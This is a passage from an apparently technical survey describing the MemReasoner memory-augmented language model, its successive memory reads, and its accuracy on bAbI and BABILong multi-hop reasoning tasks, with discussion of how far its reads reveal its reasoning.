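Even with the bottleneck, the memory is incomplete, because the decoder receives the word vectors as well as the slots. The variant with unchanged embeddings is somewhat better for inspection because each word position holds only its own word. Anything the encoder computes from context must therefore be in the slots, though still as vectors.

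### MemReasoner and its successive reads

Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, combine a vector memory with a very strict selection. Their model, MemReasoner, answers from the encoding of a single line. It has about 1.4 billion parameters, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. Asked where the football is, it works as follows:

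1. The encoder turns the question into a vector *q* and each line of the story into a vector $z_i$. It processes every line separately.
2. A small recurrent network adds information about the order of the lines, which gives $\tilde{z}_i$. Order matters because John may have moved since an earlier line.
3. The model writes the ordered vectors to a memory matrix *M*.
4. It reads from the memory with the question, which gives a readout *r*.
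5. It adds the readout to the question and reads again.
6. It finds the line whose ordered vector is closest to the last readout, and passes that line's original vector from step 1 to the decoder.
7. The decoder completes a short prompt ending in "is in the".

The reading steps are

$$r = (W q\, M^{\dagger})\, M, \qquad q \leftarrow q + \alpha r, \qquad i^{*} = \arg\min_i \lVert r - \tilde{z}_i \rVert$$

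Here *W* is a learned matrix, $\alpha$ sets how strongly a readout changes the question, and $M^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of *M*. Ignoring some added noise, *r* is the combination of stored content closest to the query. For long texts, the model then keeps the 125 lines closest to its readout and repeats the procedure on those lines.

An observer can find the nearest line after each read. For the football question, a good sequence would be "John picked up the football" followed by "John is in the playground". This sequence shows the first hop as well as the line the answer came from, which is more than a rationale model provides.

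The final line is reliable evidence of what the decoder received. The encoder processes each line separately, so the vector for "John is in the playground" can't contain facts from other lines. The decoder receives only that vector and the prompt, so it has no information about why the football is where John is.

The first read is harder to interpret because its readout can blend several lines, and the model adds the whole blend to the question, not just the nearest line. A researcher could test whether the first read matters as it seems to by replacing its readout with the vector for "Mary picked up the football" and checking whether the second read shifts to the line giving Mary's location. Das and colleagues report accuracy but no tests of this kind.

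The model was trained on short bAbI stories and tested on BABILong, where book text separates the facts. Some versions were also trained with labels for the supporting facts and penalized whenever the line nearest to a read was not the labelled fact for that hop. The table gives the accuracy.

| Question and training | No added text | 1,000 tokens | Average for 16,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
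| One fact, answers only | 97% | 90% | 89% |
| Two facts, answers only | 38% | 17% | 19% |
| Two facts, labels for 1% of examples | 76% | 43% | 28% |
| Two facts, labels for all examples | 100% | 64% | 60% |

With one hop, the model generalised very well without labels, although its training stories had at most 90 tokens. With two hops and no labels, its accuracy on long texts was close to random guessing among the six locations in bAbI. Das and colleagues attribute the failures to the second hop. Because the second read often retrieves the wrong line, this version's reads are a poor record of the required reasoning.

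Labels for 1% of the examples doubled accuracy on the short stories. But because training with these labels directly rewards reads that match the facts people marked, a match is not independent evidence that the model found these steps by itself. The reads still determine which line reaches the decoder.

Restricting the decoder lowered accuracy on short texts. The Recurrent Memory Transformer got 97.5% of the short two-fact stories right without labels, and Mamba got 95%. But both lost much of their accuracy as soon as the stories included book text.

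MemReasoner was also more accurate on new answers. When Das and colleagues replaced the locations with ones absent from the training stories, it answered 98.6% of one-fact questions correctly, compared with 74.4% for Mamba. On two-fact questions, it scored only 20.7% without labels. With 1% of the labels, it scored 49.6% according to the paper's table and 64.9% according to its text, both higher than Mamba's 45.2% with all the labels.

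In another task, the model had to find which variables held a given number, including variables defined in terms of other variables. With one hop, it scored 100% at every length up to 16,000 tokens. With two hops, it scored 28.1% on short inputs without labels, but over 90% at every length with 1% of the labels.

The number of reads doesn't show how many hops a question needed. The algorithm can keep reading until the readout stops changing, but in the bAbI experiments Das and colleagues fixed the number at two for models trained on two-fact stories and kept that setting when they gave these models one-fact questions. The version with 1% of labels answered 52% of the one-fact questions correctly, while the Recurrent Memory Transformer answered all of them correctly. An unnecessary second read may have moved the model away from a line it had already found.
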